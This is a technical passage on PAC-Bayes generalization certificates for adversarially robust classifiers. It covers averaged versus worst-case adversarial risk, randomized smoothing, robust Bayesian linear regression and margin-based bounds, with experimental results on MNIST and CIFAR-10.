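This step can overestimate the loss. Suppose there are two equally weighted voters and two perturbations, and each perturbation completely fools a different voter and leaves the other confidently right. Either perturbation causes an average loss of 0.5, but the formula gives a loss of 1 because it evaluates each voter on the perturbation that fools it.

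The formula also takes time to compute because it requires every voter's score on every perturbation. A second version of Theorem 7 replaces the sum with the vote's own averaged-max loss on the sample, plus a penalty for disagreement among voters about which perturbation is worst. The penalty is the total variation distance between each voter's worst perturbation and a single distribution, shared by all voters, over the $n$ perturbations. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The penalty can be 0 if all voters have the same worst perturbation. If their worst perturbations are spread evenly over 100 possibilities, it is 0.99, which makes the bound useless.

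### Why 100 perturbations do not count as 100 examples

The empirical risk in Theorem 6 averages over $mn$ perturbed images, but the bound's denominator is only $m$. The proof relies on *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel, 2009), which extended PAC-Bayes to dependent data for problems such as ranking.

Their method starts with a dependency graph, which has one node for each data point and an edge between any two points that are dependent. They then sort the nodes into groups with no edges inside a group. Each group is an independent sample, so the usual argument works within it. The fractional chromatic number $\chi^*$ is the smallest number of groups that will do, when a point may belong partly to several groups. For $N$ data points with the same distribution, they prove

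$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_S(Q)\,\big\|\,R_D(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\chi^*}{N}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{N+\chi^*}{\delta\chi^*}\right],$$

so the effective sample size is $N/\chi^*$.

In the adversarial setting, $N = mn$. The $n$ perturbed copies of each image are connected to one another and to nothing else. No two of them can share a group, so at least $n$ groups are needed. $n$ groups are also enough, because the first copies of all the images can form one group, the second copies another, and so on. Hence $\chi^*=n$, the effective sample size is $mn/n=m$, and the logarithm becomes $\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}$.

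With 5,000 images and 100 perturbations of each, there are 500,000 perturbed images, but the denominator stays at 5,000. For a KL term of 100 and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root form gives a gap of 0.106. Using 500,000 instead would give 0.011, about a tenth of the correct figure. The extra perturbations give a more precise estimate of how the kernel behaves on the sampled images, but no information about images outside the sample.

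The simpler argument averages over the copies of each image first. It gives a slightly tighter bound, with $2\sqrt m$ in place of $m+1$, which lowers the right-hand side by 0.0007 for $m=5{,}000$.

A dependency graph is unlikely to give a useful guarantee against attacks on the finished posterior. Such an attack depends on all the training images at once, so any two perturbed images may be dependent and the graph may contain every possible edge. Then $\chi^*=N$ and the effective sample size is 1. Even with no training errors and a KL term of 0, the bound on the error rate would be 97.5% at $\delta=0.05$. The theorem also assumes that the perturbed training images have the same distribution as new perturbed images, which is false if the attacker has memorised the sample. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) extends the approach to dependence that fades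 with distance along a graph, but it is hard to see what distance would suit images that were all used to train the same network.

### Choosing among twenty priors

In the experiments, the kernel first attacks the prior's majority vote $H_P$ using either PGD or the iterative fast gradient sign method (IFGSM), which is much like PGD without the random start. It then makes $n=100$ versions of the resulting perturbation by adding independent uniform noise between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ to each pixel.

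A prior that ignores all data would be a poor target for attacks and a poor starting point for training. Viallard and colleagues therefore learn the prior from about 7,000 images, separate from the 5,000 in the certifying sample $S$. They train for 20 epochs (passes through the 7,000 images), and each epoch produces a candidate prior with its own set of voters. The algorithm keeps the candidate that makes the fewest errors on $S$ under attack. Because this choice uses $S$, both the prior and the attack on it still depend on $S$.

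The paper's appendix concedes that this may look like "cheating" and repairs it with a union bound, which splits $\delta$ equally among the candidates, as in the earlier case of an attacker choosing from $K$ listed attacks. All $T$ candidates came from other data, so they and the attacks on them also form a list fixed before $S$, and the choice adds only $\ln T$:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\bar R_S(Q)\,\big\|\,\bar R_D(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{T(m+1)}{\delta}}{m}.$$

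With $T=20$ and $m=5{,}000$, the right-hand side increases by $\ln 20/5{,}000\approx 0.0006$. At an empirical loss of 5% and a KL term of 0, this raises the bound on the linear loss from 6.6% to 6.8%. The square-root form in Theorem 7 is more sensitive when the KL term is small. At a KL term of 0, its gap increases from 0.028 to 0.033.

The same method does not work for attacks on the posterior. Training can end at any of infinitely many distributions $Q$, so nobody can list the attacks on all of them beforehand. Using 20 checkpoints from training on $S$ itself would not qualify either, because they depend on the sample.

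### Training against one model and certifying against another

The algorithm has two stages, and the certificate is a separate calculation at the end. In order, the steps are:

1. Start from a uniform prior over randomly initialized voters. For each batch from the 7,000 images, attack the current prior's vote, then adjust the voters and their weights to reduce the linear loss on the perturbed batch.
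2. After each epoch, attack $S$ through the current candidate's vote and record the loss. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss as the prior $P$, along with its voters.
3. Freeze the voters and set $Q=P$. For each batch from $S$, attack the vote of the current $Q_t$, then adjust the voting weights to reduce the bound as computed on the perturbed batch.
4. After each epoch, attack $S$ through the vote of $Q_t$ and compute the bound's formula on the result. Keep the $Q_t$ with the lowest value.
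5. Set those perturbations aside. Attack every image in $S$ through the vote of $P$, add the 100 noise patterns, and compute the certificate for the chosen $Q$ on these images.

Only step 5 produces a certificate. The values computed in steps 3 and 4 only guide training, because they depend on perturbations that target the current model.

Selecting the best epoch in step 2 requires the union bound, because that step selects a prior and an attack, which the theorem assumes are given in advance. Step 4 needs no union bound because it selects a posterior, and the theorem already covers all posteriors.

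Training uses a single perturbation per image, because each pass through the data generates a new one. With $n=1$, all voters trivially agree on the worst perturbation, so the disagreement penalty in Theorem 7 is 0 throughout training. The penalty reappears in the certificate, where $n=100$, and the voters were not trained to reduce it.

### Results on digits and clothing

The experiments cover six two-class tasks, three from MNIST and three from Fashion-MNIST, each with about 2,000 test images. The voters are decision trees modified to have gradients. At every branching point, a tree splits the image's weight between left and right, in proportions that depend on a random half of the pixels. The tree's score is the weighted average over its leaves. The attacks take 20 steps and can change an image by at most 1 in Euclidean length or 0.1 per pixel. The experiments set $\delta$ to 0.05.

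The table gives results for two of the digit tasks under the Euclidean limit, with each tree's score rounded to $-1$ or $+1$. "Attack on prior" is the averaged risk on test images, and the bound is from Theorem 6 with the factor of 2 included. "Direct attack" is the test error under plain PGD or IFGSM without the added noise, which the paper uses to approximate the worst-case risk. The adversarially trained models were trained on the same type of attack they face in the test.

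| Digits | Training | Attack type | Attack on prior | Bound | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vs 7 | ordinary | PGD | 26.3% | 57.7% | 24.5% |
| 1 vs 7 | ordinary | IFGSM | 6.6% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| 1 vs 7 | adversarial | PGD | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| 1 vs 7 | adversarial | IFGSM | 1.3% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 4 vs 9 | ordinary | PGD | 52.0% | 105.9% | 63.2% |
| 4 vs 9 | ordinary | IFGSM | 15.7% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
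| 4 vs 9 | adversarial | PGD | 11.1% | 36.0% | 14.8% |
| 4 vs 9 | adversarial | IFGSM | 7.6% | 24.8% | 12.6% |

For the adversarially trained models, the bounds are two to three and a half times the averaged risk, and the doubling for the majority vote accounts for much of the gap. A certificate of 6.5% from 5,000 images is a strong result. The results are weaker on harder tasks such as distinguishing coats from shirts, where the PGD-trained model has an averaged risk of 30.6% and a bound of 76.8%.

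The bounds in different rows refer to different attacks, because each way of training produces its own prior and the certificate covers attacks on that prior. The fall from 57.7% to 6.5% on 1 vs 7 therefore reflects both a more robust final vote and a change in the perturbations. The direct attack gives a fairer comparison, and the improvement there is also large, from 24.5% to 2.8%.

Optimizing a bound reduced robustness only slightly. As a baseline, Viallard and colleagues ran only the first stage of the algorithm with plain PGD, which is adversarial training without PAC-Bayes. Under PGD attack, the baseline models erred on 2.7% of images for 1 vs 7 and 13.6% for 4 vs 9, compared with 2.8% and 14.8% for the bound-optimized models in the table. Error on clean images also rose only slightly. On 4 vs 9, PGD training raised it from 1.5% to 2.4%, about what the baseline showed.

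Theorem 7 gives weaker certificates. For the PGD-trained model on 1 vs 7, the averaged-max risk was 2.5%, the first version of the bound was 13.7% and the second was 14.3%. When the trees kept their unrounded scores, the first version hardly changed, at 13.6%, but the second rose to 138.9% because of the disagreement penalty. An unrounded tree usually has one perturbation that lowers its score most, and this perturbation differs between trees. A rounded tree is either right or wrong, so many perturbations tie for worst and the trees can often share a worst perturbation.

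The 100 perturbations are also a weaker test than 100 distinct attacks would be, because they are slight variations on one attack. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the added noise has a typical Euclidean length of about 0.16, compared with a radius of 1 for the attack itself. Bringing the averaged-max risk in these experiments much closer to the worst case would take a kernel with more varied perturbations, such as independent restarts of PGD.

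### Does the bound cover direct attacks?

Read literally, the certificate concerns an attacker who holds the prior but not the final model, such as someone with an early release of a classifier that its owner has since trained further. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a doctoral thesis prepared with Airbus, presents the averaged risk as one contribution to certifying machine learning for aircraft. In that setting, perturbations may come from noise rather than an adversary. If the noise has a known distribution, the averaged risk is the natural quantity to bound, and a kernel that describes the noise does not depend on any model.

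However, the paper also says that its bounds "give non-vacuous guarantees on the classical risks", meaning the worst-case risk. Its evidence is that the error under direct attack stayed below the bounds. This is true of all the results in the main text and of every appendix model trained on PGD or IFGSM perturbations.

This does not hold for all the appendix results. For 4 vs 9 with ordinary training, the direct IFGSM attack caused 44.7% errors, above the 38.7% bound from Theorem 6. A model trained with random noise as its only defence exceeded its bound by more, with 44.2% errors against 31.6%. The bound also failed with this defence on sandals against ankle boots (32.6% against 27.3%) and on 5 vs 6 (12.2% against 11.9%), though the last margin is small enough to be chance. These are the four failures among 96 combinations of task, norm, defence and attack with rounded voters. In several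 of the other combinations, the bound was above 100%, so no error rate could have exceeded it.

None of this contradicts Theorem 6, which bounds only the averaged risk. In the first of these cases, the averaged risk was 15.7%, far below the bound of 38.7%. The worst-case risk is at least as high as the averaged risk and may exceed the bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point, describing the method as optimizing a bound on a lower bound of the adversarial loss.

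The direct attacks also understate the worst case. For 1 vs 7 with ordinary training, PGD directly against the final vote produced an error rate of 24.5%, compared with 26.3% for PGD against the prior with noise added. The worst allowed perturbations would cause at least as many errors as any others in the allowed set, so the direct attack probably missed some damaging ones. The added noise may explain part of the difference, because it can push an image slightly beyond the permitted radius.

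Viallard and colleagues do prove an inequality that connects the two risks:

$$R_D^{\mathrm{adv}}(H_Q)\;\le\;R_\omega(H_Q)+\mathrm{TV}(\Pi_Q,\Delta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distribution of perturbed examples that the attack on the prior produces, and $\Pi_Q$ is the distribution induced by the most damaging attack on the final vote. Adding their total variation distance to the certificate would make it a valid bound on the worst-case risk. For 4 vs 9 with ordinary training, the two measured risks under IFGSM differ by 0.29, so this distance must be at least about that large, and the full bound would be at least 68% instead of 38.7%.

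The experiments do not include this term. It depends on $Q$, and computing it requires finding the worst perturbation of every image, which the averaged risk was meant to avoid. Mustafa and colleagues call it "very hard to estimate in practice" and conclude that the method gives no guarantee on the adversarial risk for new data.

With the kernel used in the experiments, the distance term equals 1, so the inequality is trivial. MNIST images have 256 grey levels, so there are finitely many possible images, and attacking each with one worst perturbation gives finitely many perturbed images. The noisy kernel spreads its probability continuously and gives any finite set probability zero, so the two distributions do not overlap. Choosing carefully among equally damaging perturbations could shrink the distance, but the inequality implies that it can never fall below $R_D^{\mathrm{adv}}(H_Q)-R_\omega(H_Q)$,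 which is unknown.

Later bounds avoid the term by accounting for the worst case from the start. Mustafa and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which adds noise to a classifier's inputs to make its predictions provably stable. For networks that take graphs as input, *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines the risk on the worst admissible perturbation of each input.

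## Making the worst-case attack part of the loss

Certificates built around an attack on the prior do not cover direct attacks, because their loss contains one particular attacker. Putting the most damaging allowed perturbation into the loss removes the attacker from the theorem altogether. Define

$$\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(h,z)=\max_{\varepsilon\in B}\,\ell\big(h,(x+\varepsilon,y)\big),\qquad z=(x,y).$$

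The expected value of this loss on new examples is the worst-case adversarial risk. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and computing it takes one hypothesis and one example, with nothing else from the sample. The standard theorem therefore applies without any change to its proof. Write $R_S^{\mathrm{adv}}(Q)$ and $R_D^{\mathrm{adv}}(Q)$ for the average of this loss over $Q$ on the sample and on new examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every posterior $Q$,

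$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_S^{\mathrm{adv}}(Q)\,\big\|\,R_D^{\mathrm{adv}}(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}.$$

*Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2023) starts from this bound, and Xiao and colleagues derive a similar one as a direct corollary of the PAC-Bayes theorem.

### One bound for every attacker

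Let $\omega$ be any perturbation kernel that stays inside $B$. The attacker may have chosen it after studying the sample, the prior, the posterior and even the network drawn from $Q$. For every hypothesis and every example,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\omega}\,\ell\big(h,(x+\varepsilon,y)\big)\;\le\;\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(h,z),$$

because an average never exceeds a maximum. Averaging both sides over new examples and over $Q$ shows that the attack-specific risk under $\omega$ is at most the worst-case risk. This step involves no probability over samples, so it does not matter how the attacker arrived at $\omega$. Whenever the bound on the worst-case risk holds, it covers all adaptive attacks inside $B$ at once. Nobody has to list the attacks beforehand or add $\ln K$ for the length of the list.

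The attacker who memorised the sample could flip any prediction but spared the training examples, so the formula gave a bound of 0.020 when the true error was 1. The worst-case training error, however, is 1, because the maximum covers every allowed perturbation, including those the attacker chose not to use. The bound is then also 1, which is correct but vacuous. If the limit on perturbations were 0.005 instead of 0.02, none could change the sign of $v$ and the worst-case training error would be 0. The bound of 0.020 would then hold against this attacker and any other who respects the limit.

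An attacker may know $Q$ exactly and still not know which hypothesis the Gibbs classifier will draw. Such an attacker can at best maximise the average loss over $Q$, and

$$\max_{\varepsilon\in B}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\ell\big(h,(x+\varepsilon,y)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\max_{\varepsilon\in B}\,\ell\big(h,(x+\varepsilon,y)\big).$$

The theorem bounds the expected value of the right-hand side, where the attacker sees the drawn hypothesis before choosing a perturbation. This can be far too pessimistic for an attacker who must choose before the draw. Suppose $Q$ consists of 100 equally likely hypotheses, and a different perturbation fools each one. An attacker who chooses before the draw succeeds 1% of the time, but the right-hand side is 1.

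The bound also covers the majority vote, with the usual factor of 2, but only for perturbations in $B$. If $B$ contains only small pixel changes, the bound does not cover rotated images. $B$ must be fixed before the sample is drawn, although a union bound allows certificates for several radii at once.

### The training error is the hard part

Evaluating the bound in this theorem requires the worst-case loss on the training images for networks drawn from $Q$. This maximum is infeasible to compute for large neural networks. PGD searches for a perturbation that causes a misclassification. If it finds one, the worst-case loss on that image is 1, but if it fails, a better search might still succeed. The error rate under PGD is therefore a lower bound on $R_S^{\mathrm{adv}}(Q)$, whereas a certificate needs the exact value or an upper bound.

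In the earlier example, PGD run separately against each drawn network gave a 30% training error, and so a bound of 45.5% for that attack. But if the worst allowed perturbations fool the networks on 40% of the training images, the square-root form gives a bound of 55.8% on the worst-case risk. The trainer cannot tell from the PGD result whether the worst-case training error is that high.

Overestimating the training error, however, keeps the bound valid. The value of a PAC-Bayes certificate is $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(p,c)$, the largest $q$ with $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)\le c$, where $p$ is the training error. This value never decreases as $p$ increases, so one can apply the theorem to $\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and then replace the unknown training error with anything known to be at least as large. Mustafa and colleagues prove their 2023 bound in this order. The method for overestimating the error can depend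 on the sample, because the replacement comes after the theorem is applied.

Programs called verifiers can supply such overestimates. An exact verifier encodes the network as a system of constraints and determines whether any allowed perturbation changes the prediction, but this takes too long for large networks. Conservative verifiers use looser constraints that are easier to solve, but often fail to confirm that a robust prediction is robust. Mustafa and colleagues point out that PAC-Bayes adds a further difficulty, because the verifier has to succeed on most networks drawn from $Q$, and networks with randomly disturbed weights are often less robust than the trained network at the centre.

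### Randomized smoothing

A different approach is to change the classifier so that its worst-case error becomes easy to bound. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the guarantee behind this approach in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Given a network $h$, the smoothed classifier $g$ adds Gaussian noise to the input and returns the class that $h$ predicts most often:

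$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big[h(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then $g$ returns the same class for every input closer to $x$ than

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

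in Euclidean distance. The runner-up's probability is at most $1-p_A$, so the radius is at least $\tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Moving the image by a distance $b$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the original and shifted clouds overlap heavily if $b$ is small compared with $\tau$. Suppose $h$ predicts class A on a region that contains a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. The shift reduces this share most if the region is a half-space and the cloud moves directly out of it, in which case the share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-b/\tau)$. With $\tau=0.5$, $b=1$ and $p_A=97.7\%$, it falls to 50%, where the prediction could change. The argument depends only on $h$'s predictions on noisy copies, so it works for a network of any size.

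The table shows what share of the noisy copies must agree before this formula certifies a prediction.

| Radius to certify | Noise $\tau=0.25$ | Noise $\tau=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| 1.0 | 99.997% | 97.7% |

More noise lowers the agreement needed, but it also hides more of the image, so agreement is harder to reach.

Certificates of this kind concern one image at a time. Mustafa and colleagues combined them with PAC-Bayes in 2024 to bound the worst-case error on new images. They draw weights from $Q$ and smooth the resulting network. Their robust loss $\tilde\ell$ equals the ordinary 0-1 loss of the smoothed classifier if

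$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\ge \frac{2b}{\tau},$$

and equals 1 otherwise. A prediction thus counts as an error if it is wrong, or if it is right but too uncertain to certify at radius $b$. If the prediction passes the test, no perturbation shorter than $b$ can change it, so $\tilde\ell$ equals the worst-case loss. If it fails, $\tilde\ell$ is 1, which the worst-case loss cannot exceed. Theorem 1 of the paper follows:

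$$R_D^{\mathrm{adv}}(Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\tilde R_S(Q),\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}\right),$$

where $\tilde R_S(Q)$ is the average robust loss on the sample and the risk on the left is that of the smoothed networks.

Computing $\tilde R_S(Q)$ requires only noise drawn independently of the sample, the networks and any attacker. It involves no attack on the training images, so the certificate does not have to account for what such an attack depended on.

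### Estimating the robust loss by sampling

The probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ are themselves unknown, so the procedure estimates them and adds a margin for error. It works as follows.

1. Draw 300 networks from $Q$.
2. For each network and each image in the certifying sample, classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
3. Classify 10,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that class appears. Fresh copies are necessary because the class won on the first 100 partly by luck.
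4. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit on $p_A$ that is too high with probability at most $\alpha=0.001$.
5. Record an error if the class is wrong, if the limit is at most one half, or if it is too low to certify the radius.

Let $\hat e$ be the error rate over all pairs of a network and an image. The paper's appendix derives the final certificate by applying three corrections to $\hat e$ in turn. The first adds $\alpha$ and two very small terms to allow for confidence limits that came out too high. The second applies $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(\cdot,\ln(2/\delta')/300)$ to account for drawing only 300 networks from $Q$. The third applies the PAC-Bayes bound to account for new images. Each step fails with probability at most 0.01, so the certificate holds with 97% confidence.

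Correcting for the use of only 300 networks raises an error rate of 30% to 39.0% before PAC-Bayes adds anything. Drawing 3,000 networks would lower this to 32.8% but take ten times as much computation. The formula in the paper's main text uses the number of images where the appendix uses the number of networks. With 15,000 images, the main-text version would give only 31.2%. The appendix is right, because more images do not make 300 networks more representative of $Q$. The paper does not specify which version produced its published curves, so their exact height is somewhat uncertain.

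The procedure requires a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues set aside 15,000 images, 30% of the training data, to learn the posterior and compute the certificate. Running 10,100 noisy copies of each image through 300 networks takes about 45 billion network evaluations. Training and certification together took about 30 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

Each training step draws weights from the current $Q$, runs 10 steps of PGD against the average output over four noisy copies, and adjusts $Q$ to lower a smooth version of the PAC-Bayes bound on the perturbed batch. These attacks depend on the sample, but they affect only which $Q$ training produces.

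### Certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mustafa and colleagues tested a small convolutional network with 4.8 million weights on MNIST and a 16-layer network with 41 million weights on CIFAR-10. The main experiments used a noise level of 0.5 and training attacks of length up to 1. The paper plots certified error against the radius but gives no table of values. On both datasets the bounds were non-vacuous and only slightly above the certified error measured on held-out images. The gap between the training certificate and the risk bound was about the same for both networks, although the larger one has more than eight times as many weights.

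All the main results use priors learned from the part of the training data that is not used to compute the certificate. With a data-independent prior, the CIFAR-10 posterior did no better than random guessing. Removing the KL term from the training objective improved the training error but made the certificates vacuous.

Adversarial training improved the certificates on both datasets. Mustafa and colleagues had expected it to widen the gap between performance on training data and on new data, since it makes the task harder, but the gap hardly changed. Ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produces gaps of around 50 percentage points, though the comparison is loose because the KL penalty and the smoothing used here both restrict what the network can learn.

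Lowering the noise to 0.25 gave better bounds against weak attacks, but the bounds collapsed at radii of 0.7 and above. Most of this collapse comes from the sampling procedure. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the lower confidence limit on $p_A$ is only about 99.93%. The largest certifiable radius is therefore about 3.2 times the noise level, which is 0.8 for noise of 0.25 and 1.6 for noise of 0.5.

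This ceiling makes it hard to cover the attacks that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, which can change every pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. An image has 3,072 values. If they run from 0 to 1, changing all of them by the maximum gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, which exceeds the ceiling of 1.6. The paper's experiments also standardize the images, so a radius of 1 there may not mean a Euclidean length of 1 on this scale. Mustafa and colleagues list the restriction to Euclidean distance as a limitation and suggest using smoothing designed for other norms.

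Adversarial training without smoothing may not give networks with a low worst-case error. A proposition in the paper shows why random weights are a problem. In a linear model, the damage from the worst perturbation is proportional to the length of the weight vector, and independent noise usually makes that vector longer. Suppose 10,000 weights have total length 5, and noise with standard deviation 0.05 is added to each. The typical length rises to about 7.1, so the worst perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the score by about 3.5 instead of 2.5. The noise is necessary to keep the PAC-Bayes KL term finite. Smoothing the inputs counteracts its effect by limiting how quickly the prediction probabilities can change, whatever the weights are.

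Experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. The error rate of unsmoothed deterministic networks under PGD was higher than the certified training error of the smoothed networks. The comparison is strong because PGD gives a lower bound on worst-case error, while the certificate gives an upper bound except with small probability. Networks trained without noise gave poor certificates when noise was added only at certification time.

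The smoothed classifier also takes more computation to use, because a real system has to classify a finite number of noisy copies of each input and take a vote. The theorem covers the class that wins over all possible noise, and the system may occasionally choose another class when the vote is close. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes and smoothing to majority votes, and proposes improving them with an easily computed penalty on the size of the weight matrices.

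### Linear regression, where the worst attack has a formula

For some models the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so finding it does not require smoothing or a search. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) study one such model in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*. It is a linear model with weights $\theta$ that predicts a number $\theta^\top x$, and the label $y$ equals the prediction of some true $\theta^*$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

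Moving $x$ by a distance $b$ can change the prediction by at most $b\|\theta\|$. The attacker does most damage by moving along $\theta$ in the direction that takes the prediction further from the label:

$$\tilde x = x+b\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta^\top x-y)\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The worst-case attack increases the prediction error from $|y-\theta^\top x|$ to $|y-\theta^\top x|+b\|\theta\|$. For weights $(3,4)$ and $b=0.5$, an error of 1 becomes 3.5, and the squared error rises from 1 to 12.25. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which equals the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant, so substituting the larger error gives the worst-case loss exactly. The same paper shows that for related models, such as logistic regression, it is enough to try both directions along $\theta$ and keep the worse one.

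The perturbation depends on $\theta$, which is harmless, as with any attack on the hypothesis being scored. Sabanayagam and colleagues define their robust posterior by weighting each $\theta$ in the prior $P$ by the exponential of minus its total worst-case loss:

$$Q_b(\theta)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^m \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta,z_i)\Big).$$

Among all distributions, this one minimises the average worst-case training loss plus $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/m$, the two parts of the bound that depend on $Q$.

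Squared errors have no upper limit, so the standard theorem for losses between 0 and 1 does not apply. The paper uses a version for losses whose large deviations are rare enough. Its price is a term that depends on how variable the loss can be. When the attack has the same radius in training and testing, this term is

$$\frac{c(d-1)+1+\sigma_x^2\|\theta^*\|^2/\sigma^2}{1-c},\qquad c=\frac{2\sigma_p^2(\sigma_x^2+b^2)}{\sigma^2},$$

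where $d$ is the number of input features, $\sigma_x^2$ is the mean squared length of an input, and $\sigma_p^2$ is the prior variance of each weight. The theorem requires $c<1$, so a larger attack radius demands a narrower prior.

This term does not shrink as the sample grows, and it is never below 1. The paper's synthetic experiment uses $d=5$, $\sigma^2=1/9$, $\sigma_p^2=0.01$ and $\|\theta^*\|^2=0.5$. With these values, and with $\sigma_x^2=1$ and $b=0.1$, the term is about 7.6, while the test losses on the paper's real datasets were mostly between 1 and 1.25. The term also contains the length of the true weight vector, which is unknown in practice, so a user has to assume an upper limit on it. According to the paper, its bounds may look conservative.

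For a posterior trained without attacks but tested against them, the certificate has an additional problem. It includes the term

$$\frac{d\,b^2\sigma_p^2}{\sigma^2-2mb^2\sigma_p^2},$$

whose denominator falls as $m$ grows. With the same values, it reaches zero at about 556 examples, and beyond that the formula gives a negative penalty and no longer makes sense as a bound. The certificate for the robust posterior at a matching radius has no such term.

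On all seven real datasets tested, at a radius of 0.1, the robust posterior had a lower average loss under attack. On the abalone data, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish, the loss under attack fell from 1.254 to 1.218. On data about the noise of aircraft wing sections, the difference (1.219 against 1.218) was smaller than the variation between runs. The clean loss was slightly higher on five datasets and slightly lower on two.

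### Norm-based bounds for a single network

The bounds above apply to randomized predictors. PAC-Bayes can also be applied to one network with fixed weights $w$, by showing that small random changes to the weights hardly affect its predictions. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues introduced this method for clean data in 2017. It relies on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A network errs when its margin is zero or negative.

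Let $Q$ be the distribution of $w+u$, where $u$ is random noise, and suppose the noise changes every margin by less than $\gamma/2$. If the fixed network errs on an image, the noisy network has a margin below $\gamma/2$ there. And if the noisy network has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on a training image, the fixed network has a margin below $\gamma$. Applying PAC-Bayes to the noisy network in between gives the weight-perturbation lemma. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

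$$R_D(w)\;\le\;R_S^{\gamma}(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{6m}{\delta}}{m-1}},$$

where $R_S^\gamma(w)$ is the share of training images with a margin of at most $\gamma$. The noise only has to be harmless with probability one half, because restricting $Q$ to the harmless draws roughly doubles the KL term at most. The more noise the network tolerates, the wider $Q$ and $P$ can be, and the smaller the KL term.

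Under attack, changing the weights also changes the worst perturbation. The original lemma compares the outputs of two networks, with weights $w$ and $w+u$, on the same image. A direct extension has to compare the first network's output at $x+\varepsilon_w$ with the second's at $x+\varepsilon_{w+u}$, and these inputs may be far apart even when $u$ is tiny. For example, suppose two points in the allowed region are almost equally damaging. The network gives the correct class a score of 5 and a wrong class 6 at one point, and 0 and 1 at the other. A slight change in the weights can move the attack from one point to the other, changing both scores by 5.

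In 2018, Farzan Farnia, Jesse Zhang and David Tse limited this movement by assuming that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has length at least $\kappa$ everywhere near the data. Their attacks follow the gradient's direction, which can reverse after a small change in the weights if the gradient is very short. The lower limit on its length prevents this. But $\kappa$ is in the denominator of their bound, which becomes infinite as $\kappa$ approaches zero. The assumption is also hard to check, and very confident networks may violate it. The result covers specific gradient attacks, each with its own constant, rather than the worst case.

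Xiao and colleagues removed the assumption by comparing worst-case margins instead of outputs. Let $M_w(x')$ be the margin of the network $w$ at the input $x'$, and let $x_w$ and $x_{w'}$ be the allowed inputs where the networks $w$ and $w'$ have their lowest margins. The margin of $w$ at $x_w$ is no higher than at $x_{w'}$, so

$$M_w(x_w)-M_{w'}(x_{w'})\;\le\;M_w(x_{w'})-M_{w'}(x_{w'}).$$

The right-hand side compares the two networks at the same input, which the methods for clean data can handle. Exchanging $w$ and $w'$ gives the bound in the opposite direction. The worst-case margin therefore changes by no more than the largest change in margin at any single allowed input, however far the perturbation moves. In the example with two damaging points, the margin is $-1$ at both. Similarly, the new weights in the earlier linear model changed the worst perturbation but not the damage it did.

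Their bound then looks almost the same as the one for clean data. For a network with $L$ layers of width at most $k$, weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, and inputs of length at most $C$, they prove that for every $w$

$$R_D^{\mathrm{adv}}(w)-R_S^{\mathrm{adv},\gamma}(w)\;\le\;O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(C+b)^2L^2k\ln(Lk)\,\Psi(w)+\ln\frac{Lm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2m}}\right),$$

$$\Psi(w)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

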